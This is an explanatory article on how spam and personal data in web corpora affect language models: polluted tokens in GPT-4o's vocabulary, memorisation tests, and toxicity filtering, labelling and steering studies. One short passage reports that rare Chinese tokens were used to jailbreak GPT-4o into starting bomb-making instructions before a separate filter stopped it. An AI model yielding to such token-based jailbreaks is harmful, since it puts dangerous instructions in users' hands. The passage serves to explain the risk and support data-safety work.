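GPT-4o often can't make sense of its own polluted tokens. Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to explain each token and, separately, to repeat it. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations, and a repetition counted only if it was exact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ordinary Chinese tokens and for polluted ones:

| Model | Explain, ordinary | Explain, polluted | Repeat, ordinary | Repeat, polluted |
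|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is a useful comparison because its older vocabulary splits these phrases into several smaller tokens. It still does 14 points worse at explaining them, presumably because slang and site names are hard to explain, and some of GPT-4o's 44-point fall must have the same cause. Repeating a phrase doesn't require understanding it, and GPT-4 Turbo makes no mistakes on that task, while GPT-4o fails almost half the time. This suggests that the tokens themselves are the problem. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o and also traced such errors to the tokenizer.

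### Estimating frequency from a token's number

BPE numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, and it creates the most frequent ones first. Zhang and colleagues used this to estimate how often a phrase occurred in text they couldn't see. They assumed that the frequency F of token number i roughly follows

F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

where a and b are constants. If b were −1, for example, token 200,000 would occur half as often as token 100,000. On a logarithmic scale the formula is a straight line, so they trained tokenizers on public corpora, counted the tokens and fitted lines to the results. The middle line has half of the tokens on each side and gives the estimate. An upper and a lower line enclose nearly all of the tokens.

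Each token's estimated frequency is multiplied by its length in bytes. The polluted share of a corpus is the total for the polluted tokens divided by the total for all Chinese tokens.

The researchers tested this method on mC4, which is public, so the estimate can be checked against a direct count. They trained a tokenizer on a random sample of it, labelled the polluted tokens automatically, and estimated that these made up 3.13% of the Chinese text. The actual figure was 2.14%. The estimate was almost 50% too high, but that is accurate enough to tell a corpus with 2% from one with 20%. The method was less accurate at dividing the total between gambling, pornography and the other kinds.

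The 2.14% is only a rough measure of spam in mC4, because it leaves out the ordinary words on spam pages and includes phrases like "watch online" on legitimate ones. It doesn't contradict the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, who found no pornography in mC4's Chinese text, because their sample was small enough to miss a problem of this size.

One page from mC4 shows how such text gets through. It comes from a Chinese news site and is mostly ordinary, but the gambling phrase 大发快三 appears 67 times in blocks at the top and bottom, a total of only 268 characters. A classifier that scores whole pages could easily accept the page, while a blocklist containing the phrase would probably delete the news story along with the spam.

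### The estimate for one performer

GPT-4o's vocabulary includes the full Chinese name of a Japanese adult performer as token 185,946. Zhang and colleagues estimate that pages mentioning this performer made up about 0.5% of the Chinese text in GPT-4o's training data. They reached the figure in two steps:

1. The formula gives the name itself 0.000085% of the Chinese text.
2. They collected pages containing the name from Common Crawl, measured the share of the text on those pages that the name makes up, and divided the first figure by that share.

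The second share must have been about 0.017%, or one part in 5,900. The estimate therefore multiplies a very small number by 5,900. If the pages in OpenAI's data repeated the name twice as densely, the estimate would halve to 0.25%.

As a check, they mixed pages about the performer into the Pile at a share of 0.5% and trained a new tokenizer. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, while clearly larger or smaller shares gave worse matches. Three shorter pieces of the name that are also GPT-4o tokens landed close to their numbers there too.

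But the Pile is mostly English, so this test supports a share of 0.5% of all the text, whereas the formula gives a share of the Chinese text. Both could be right only if nearly all of OpenAI's text was Chinese. If Chinese made up 5% of it, for instance, 0.5% of the Chinese would be 0.025% of the whole, and the test suggests that a share that small would have given the name a different number. The 0.5% is best read as a sign that such pages were common.

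Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", which is token 188,633. This figure probably compares how much text the two strings take up. It can't be a ratio of occurrences, because the two token numbers differ by only 1.4%, and under any plausible version of the formula the strings would be almost equally frequent. But the name has five characters and the greeting has two, so multiplying frequency by length would give almost exactly the published figure.

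### How well the method transfers

The estimates for GPT-4o depend on lines fitted to other corpora. To test whether such lines apply across corpora, Zhang and colleagues fitted the upper and lower lines on one corpus and checked how many of the polluted tokens in another fell between them. They used the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS, a multilingual corpus made for BLOOM.

At least 96% did when the target was the Pile, C4 or ROOTS, but only 60% to 69% did when it was Dolma, depending on which of the others supplied the lines. They attribute this to the wider spread of frequencies in Dolma. But by their own measure, the gap between the upper and lower lines is barely wider in Dolma than in the Pile (0.68 against 0.66), so something else is probably involved.

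The test was also easier than the real task. Of the four corpora, only ROOTS has much Chinese, so the researchers added the same collection of Chinese pages to all of them, at 10% of the total. The polluted tokens they were predicting therefore came largely from the same pages each time. OpenAI's Chinese text could differ from that collection in ways the test doesn't cover, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's corpus behaves more like C4 or Dolma.

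### Undertrained tokens

A larger uncertainty is whether the model was trained on this spam at all. A vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ from the text used to train the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer early, then keep improving their filters for months. If a later filter removes the gambling pages, the gambling tokens stay in the vocabulary but rarely or never appear in the training text.

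Each token has its own vector, which starts out random and changes as the model trains on text containing that token. A token that hardly occurs in training, which researchers call undertrained, keeps a nearly random vector, and the model may respond to it with nonsense. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that made earlier OpenAI models give bizarre answers. Sander Land, an engineer at Cohere who has studied these tokens, told MIT Technology Review that the username was probably in the text used to build the tokenizer but missing from the text used to train the model.

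On this account, GPT-4o's trouble with polluted tokens suggests that OpenAI filtered out much of the spam, but too late to keep it out of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues instead think that the spam was in the main training text but absent from the later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Their evidence is that GPT-4o, when given one polluted token, tends to answer with others, as if it had learned that they occur together, like the gambling phrases on the mC4 news page.

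Absence from the later stages doesn't seem enough to explain the failures. Many ordinary Chinese names must also be rare in those stages, yet GPT-4o repeats ordinary tokens correctly 96% of the time. A model could also confuse polluted tokens with each other simply because their vectors had changed too little to distinguish them. Most likely, the model was trained on some of the spam, but much less of it than the tokenizer was.

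BPE can also produce undertrained tokens without any filtering. In the eight-line example, 毛片 occurs six times, but once BPE adds the longer token 免费毛片, five of those occurrences become part of it, and 毛片 appears as its own token only once. The shorter pieces of the performer's name are probably undertrained for the same reason, since they hardly ever occur outside the full name.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* tests the question on newer models and argues that GPT-5 must have been trained on phrases from adult websites, because it can identify some of these tokens. GPT-5 recognises the Chinese for "watch porn films for free" but fails on many of the lottery phrases. Recognising a phrase shows that it appeared somewhere in the training data, but it could have come from a public list of words to block. The article also uses the length of each token's vector as a clue to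 how much training the token received, though one reader objected that too many other things affect that length.

The problem has consequences beyond odd translations. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon, used rare Chinese tokens to make GPT-4o start giving bomb-making instructions, which it would normally refuse to do. A separate safety system blocked the answer before GPT-4o finished it.

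### Models that use the vocabulary in 2026

OpenAI kept the vocabulary long after the news reports. Zhang and colleagues note in the published version of their paper that GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models also use it. OpenAI confirms this for gpt-oss, whose tokenizer adds some markers for formatting chats, bringing the total to 201,088 tokens.

docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.7.0*, the documentation for an independent tokenizer library, lists the same vocabulary for every version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. docs.rs' *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, which documents another library, agrees on the GPT-5 series. Independent programmers might simply assume that a new model uses the old vocabulary, but the changelog of OpenAI's own library, reproduced on GitHub (2026), also lists no new one in the two releases after it added support for GPT-5.

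If the libraries are correct, OpenAI kept the same vocabulary even when it fully retrained its base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes that retraining, which would have been a natural time to replace the tokenizer. OpenAI may have had good reasons to keep it. Changing a vocabulary means changing every program that counts tokens, and the 773 polluted tokens make up only 0.4% of the list.

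It isn't clear whether the GPT-6 models also use it. The first of the two libraries doesn't list them, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's context window and prices but doesn't name its tokenizer.

### Using a vocabulary to check a filter

Land advises building the tokenizer from text that has been through the same filters as the model's training data. A developer who notices the problem too late for that can instead delete a bad token from the vocabulary, so that the tokenizer splits the phrase into smaller, more common pieces.

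The same idea works as a quick test of a filter. Zhang and colleagues had to guess at OpenAI's training text, but someone building a corpus can train a BPE tokenizer on a sample of their own filtered pages and ask a native speaker to read the few hundred longest tokens. This takes an hour or two and needs no word segmenter, so it should work in Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese as well as in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues studied only Chinese, but GPT-4o's vocabulary also has Thai phrases such as วิเคราะห์บอลวันนี้ ("football analysis today"), which may come from betting sites.

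Reading the tokens finds only text that repeats word for word, so it can't replace reading a random sample of pages. A corpus could be full of pornographic stories without a single phrase from them becoming a token. But reading the tokens is a good way to find adverts, including those with slang or site names that no blocklist has yet. On the mC4 news page, it would reveal 大发快三, and the developer could delete the lines with that phrase and keep the article.

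## What models learn from the material that remains

Every filter misses something, so models train on some phone numbers, insults and pornography. A model might repeat a phone number to anyone who asks, or learn nothing from one that appeared once in its training data. Toxic text can make a model both more likely to write insults and better at recognising them, so its effect is harder to judge.

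### Testing for memorisation with a prefix

The usual test for memorisation gives the model a prefix, the p tokens just before a passage in the training data. The model then continues by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If it produces the passage exactly, the passage counts as memorised at prefix length p. A longer prefix usually makes exact reproduction easier because it identifies the page more closely.

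Subramani and colleagues ran this test on 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile, all confirmed by hand when they measured the precision of their detectors. They gave up to 80 tokens of prefix to six models from the Pythia series, which learned from the Pile. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, repeated 13.6% of the items exactly. The smallest, with 160 million, repeated 2.7%. The published percentages imply these counts:

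| Parameters | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 | 66 |

Larger models repeated more email and IP addresses, up to a point. Phone numbers showed little trend, but so few were repeated that one would be hard to see. The sample wasn't a simple random one, so the email rate of nearly 20% isn't an estimate for the whole Pile. The text was mostly English, and the phone numbers were all from the US and Canada.

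Subramani and colleagues also gave partial credit for near misses. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn the model's answer into the right one, divided by the length of the right one, and subtracted the result from 1. With only 10 tokens of prefix, the largest model still scored 0.34 on average. This score is hard to interpret, because an invented address that ends in ".com" gets some credit too. The models were also about five times as likely to get a phone number's area code right as the whole number, but an area code can often be guessed from a city named on the page.

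### Controlling for cues in the prompt

Guessing can also affect exact matches. If the prefix mentions Anna Keller, a model might produce anna.keller@example.com without ever having seen that address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt:

cue = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the answer ÷ length of the answer

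They ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they calculated the cue separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, left out endings like ".com", and averaged the two in proportion to their lengths. Take the prompt "Write to Anna Keller at":

| Address | Before the @ | After the @ | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| anna.keller@example.com | 10 of 10 characters | 2 of 7 | 12 ÷ 17 = 0.71 |
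| k7f2q@example.com | 1 of 5 characters | 2 of 7 | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 |

A model that produces the second address from this prompt has probably memorised it, whereas the first could be a guess.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, in 32 languages. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before an address or number, with the owner's name, or with just a general request such as "Please list some personal email addresses." The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

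| Prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens before it | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| The owner's name, sometimes with another detail | 172 (0.06%) | 12 (under 0.01%) |
| A general request | 140 (0.29%) | 2,074 (0.28%) |

With the 100-token prompts, the average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only email addresses with a cue below 0.5, the model got almost none right.

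The best evidence that the model was guessing comes from 16,826 further samples whose email addresses weren't in the training text. At the same cue level, the model produced these addresses about as often as the ones it had trained on. It can't have memorised addresses it never saw, so most of its successes on the training text were probably guesses too. A few look more like real memorisation. The 13-billion-parameter model produced one email address from a Belarusian page with a cue of 0, and one phone number from an English page with a cue of 0.2.

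The third row of the table is harder to interpret because some of the generated phone numbers would match real ones by chance. If the 2,074 real numbers are 0.28% of those generated, the model generated about 740,000. Luo and colleagues consider this leakage negligible. They could test for chance matches by counting how many of the generated numbers match real ones that weren't in the training text.

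They also tried eight methods that use a model's probabilities to judge whether it was trained on a passage containing an email address. The methods scored between about 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and no language scored clearly higher or lower than the others.

### Memorisation in Thai and Chinese

Of the 32 languages, only Thai and Chinese are written without spaces. With the 100-token prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model produced 4 of about 1,250 email addresses from Thai pages and none of about 510 from Chinese pages. It produced 21 of 2,000 from English pages and 67 of 2,000 from Swedish pages. The difference may be due to the script, because a Thai page often gives a person's name in Thai letters, which the model can't copy into an email address.

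The true rate for Chinese could still be as high as about 0.6%, and the study doesn't include Japanese, Lao, Khmer or Burmese.

MADLAD-400 covered many more languages, but tested for memorised text of any kind. A translation model with 3 billion parameters was given 50 tokens from its training text and asked to translate them into the same language. A correct answer repeats the 50 tokens. If the model also produced the next 50 tokens of the original, the text counted as memorised. In 257 of 370 languages, this never happened in 2,000 attempts per language, which suggests a rate below about 0.15% in each. When the model had to translate into a different language, it showed no memorisation in 130 of 146 languages.

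Allowing small differences in wording raised the rates. The test also misses anything much shorter than 50 tokens, such as a phone number, so a model could pass it in Khmer and still have memorized someone's number.

### Why the two rates differ

Pythia repeated nearly 20% of the email addresses in its test, while Luo and colleagues' largest model repeated only 1.08%. Cues don't explain this gap, because the 1.08% includes the addresses with high cues. Part of the gap may come from the 15-token limit Luo and colleagues set on answers, since a longer address would always count as a miss.

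The choice of addresses probably matters more. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, on that corpus's messages from the energy company Enron. It produced only 0.95% of the addresses. Subramani and colleagues' sample may have included more addresses that occur many times, such as contacts in software documentation, and models memorise repeated text more easily.

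The prefix test measures what someone who already has the surrounding text can extract from the model. The cue-controlled test comes closer to measuring how much of that extraction depends on the detail being in the training data, which is what a filter's developer needs to know. Masking anna.keller@example.com won't stop a model from predicting it, but masking a phone number or an unusual username should help, because a model can rarely predict those.

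A high cue doesn't prove that a model guessed a particular answer, since it can memorise a predictable address too. Larger models also produced more addresses in both studies, and neither study tested a model close in size to today's largest.

### How one person's data affects another's

Masking some people's details can change what a model reveals about others. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron messages into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 ten-token prompts from Common Crawl and searched its output for the addresses.

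Adding more addresses to the training data led models to reveal more of the addresses already in it. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and one trained on all of them revealed 283. The first tenth of the addresses was in every version of the data, and the model trained on the full set revealed more than seven times as many of these as the model trained on that tenth alone.

When the researchers deleted every address the model had revealed and retrained it from the same starting point, it revealed others. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain this, because five models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer different addresses. The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the original model, which suggests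 that it had almost memorised them.

These results are compatible, because masking half of the addresses would reduce the total revealed by about 80% (from 283 to 57) but could still leave a few people worse off than before. This is a reason to mask as many addresses as possible, and to test the model again after removing someone's data at their request.

Some email addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had been trained on other text with similar names. Borkar and colleagues found 177 of these, and when they removed the text with overlapping names, only 10 could still be extracted. A filter that masks an email address but leaves the owner's name throughout the corpus might therefore be less effective than it looks.

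Some of these effects could also come from guessing. Work email addresses often follow a pattern such as first name, full stop, surname, and a model that has seen more of them may be better at guessing real ones. The experiments used English text and fine-tuning, so the numbers may not hold for pretraining on a Thai or Chinese crawl.

Deduplication should also help, since it removes the repeated copies that models memorise most easily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives this as a reason for removing duplicates and near-duplicates before training.

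### Filtering out toxic text

Most experiments on harmful text deal with toxicity, which includes insults, threats and hatred as well as obscenity. They provide only indirect evidence about pornography, and even weaker evidence about spam such as the adverts behind GPT-4o's polluted tokens.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, provided an early large test. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile, using C4 without its word list. To filter the text, they used Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned each model on question-answering tasks and compared it with one trained on the unfiltered text. The results for C4 were:

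| Pages removed | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7% |

Stricter filters made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. The models trained with the reverse filter in the last row recognised it best.

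The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, which could explain some of the loss in question answering. But a quality filter that removed 54% raised the average score by 0.7%, so the kind of text removed must also matter. In C4, the highly toxic pages were about 2.5 times as long as average, and toxic pages tended to score higher for quality than harmless ones. Similarly, the books in the Pile were well written but had more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Leaving them out made a model less toxic but lowered its question-answering score by 2.7%.

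### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, so the toxicity of the base model may not matter much if later training can correct it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether including toxic text in the training data makes this correction easier. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, with two models at each level.

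They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. Steering changes the model's internal activations while it writes, pushing them away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts:

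| Correction | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, no 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

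Before correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained only on C4, but any of the corrections made it the less toxic of the two. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and larger shares made the corrected models somewhat more toxic again.

Li and colleagues think this happens because a model trained on few toxic examples doesn't represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so suppressing it damages those concepts too. They tested the idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others,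 and became less so as they added examples of it.

The steering results look less impressive given the damage to the model's general ability. Li and colleagues measured this damage by loss, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23 in the model trained on 4chan and to 2.88 in the other model. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a similar loss of 2.85. It was then much less toxic than the strongly steered other model on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

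The DPO results are stronger evidence, because toxicity fell a lot on both tests while the loss was nearly the same (2.73 against 2.71). DPO is also closer to what developers normally do.

Li and colleagues also used 200 adversarial prompts to try to get harmful answers from the models. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the other model, a difference that could be due to chance.

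### Safety training from the start

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering with several other methods to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for safety from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the worse score, to miss as little harmful text as possible. They had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the harm, and turned some of the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted a special tag into harmful passages, so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to lead to that tag.

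The share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on standard benchmarks, though the model also refused some harmless requests. This result comes from filtering combined with other measures, so it doesn't show what filtering alone would achieve.

Rewriting can also lose information. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and child. The opening of the conversation mentions neither the city nor the year, although the rewrite does remove the website's invitation to sign in and comment.

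*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not tendencies like rudeness, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Models trained without text related to biological threats lacked dangerous knowledge and were hard to teach it through further training. But the paper notes that other researchers, including Maini and colleagues, found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack, even after safety training. If the proposed explanation is right, masking phone numbers should work better than filtering out insults, because a phone number is a precise piece of knowledge.

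Research on image generators offers some evidence that filtering can't remove every unsafe tendency. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 13% to 23% of the time. With one text encoder, the rate was 16.6% after training on no unsafe images and 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe. Later fine-tuning raised the rate for every model, even when all of the new images were safe. Text models may behave differently, but a developer who relies on filtering should retest the model after each later stage of training.

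### Removing toxic text or labelling it

Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes adding either a toxicity score or a sentence identifying the text as toxic or non-toxic. A user can then request non-toxic text by starting the prompt with the matching label. Only 4.14% of the samples in that project scored above 0.5 for toxicity, so few would need a toxic label.

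Li and colleagues tried labelling on their own models. With sentence labels, toxicity fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen but hardly changed on Real Toxicity Prompts (31.2 to 30.1). Loss rose from 2.60 to 2.73, perhaps because the labels made the training text less natural. Labelling therefore seems promising but unreliable.

Mistakes do less damage when pages are labelled instead of filtered. If a classifier mistakes a page of medical advice for pornography, a filter deletes the page, while a wrong label leaves the text in place. *Towards Safer Pretraining* found that toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web corpora it examined, while pages that discuss harmful subjects without promoting them made up 3.4% to 10.6%. A crude filter could easily delete more of these discussions than of the toxic text. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies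 in which removing toxic text left models with less writing in dialects and about minorities, much as C4's word list did.

The main argument for removing toxic text is that it doesn't rely on later training to correct the model. If the text stays in, anyone who uses the base model directly gets a more toxic model, and someone who downloads an open model can undo some of the later corrections. Removal is also clearly right for sexual material involving children, whatever its effect on the model.

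There is little reason to keep most pornographic and gambling spam, even with a label, because thousands of copies of the same advert teach a model very little about language or harm. There is a much stronger case for keeping sex education, court reports and novels with explicit scenes. A developer could keep a small labelled share of hateful or graphic text, but only after checking that the finished model benefits. Li and colleagues got their best results with 10%, but they used a small model and one unusual forum, and they advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

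### A cleaner Thai corpus and a lower safety score

These experiments on toxic text, including those on labels, used English. Mangosteen provides some evidence from Thai, though it wasn't designed to answer this question. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues gave four models with 8 billion parameters the same Thai instruction training and tested them on SEA-HELM:

| Model | Safety score (higher is better) |
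|---|---|
| Typhoon 2 | 23.74 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 17.21 |
| SEA-LION v3, trained further on Mangosteen | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.47 |

Filtering the Mangosteen corpus for pornography, gambling and offensive words did not by itself make the model safer. The model's safety score fell by more than 10 points after training on the filtered text.

One possible reason is that training on more than 47 billion tokens of ordinary text weakened what the Mangosteen model had already learned about safety, since it started from a version of SEA-LION trained to follow instructions. Another is that its training text contained too little toxic Thai. SEA-HELM's safety test has mainly measured whether models can recognise toxic posts, and Longpre and colleagues found that models were worse at this after filtering. A low score doesn't mean that the model writes more pornography or insults.

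Someone could separate these explanations by training two copies of SEA-LION further, one on the finished web text and one on the same text before content filtering. If both scored badly, the filters would be an unlikely cause. The content filters removed little text, so the difference in scores might be small, and measuring it would take several runs of each version. The test should include writing Thai as well as recognising toxic posts, because filtering can improve one and harm the other.
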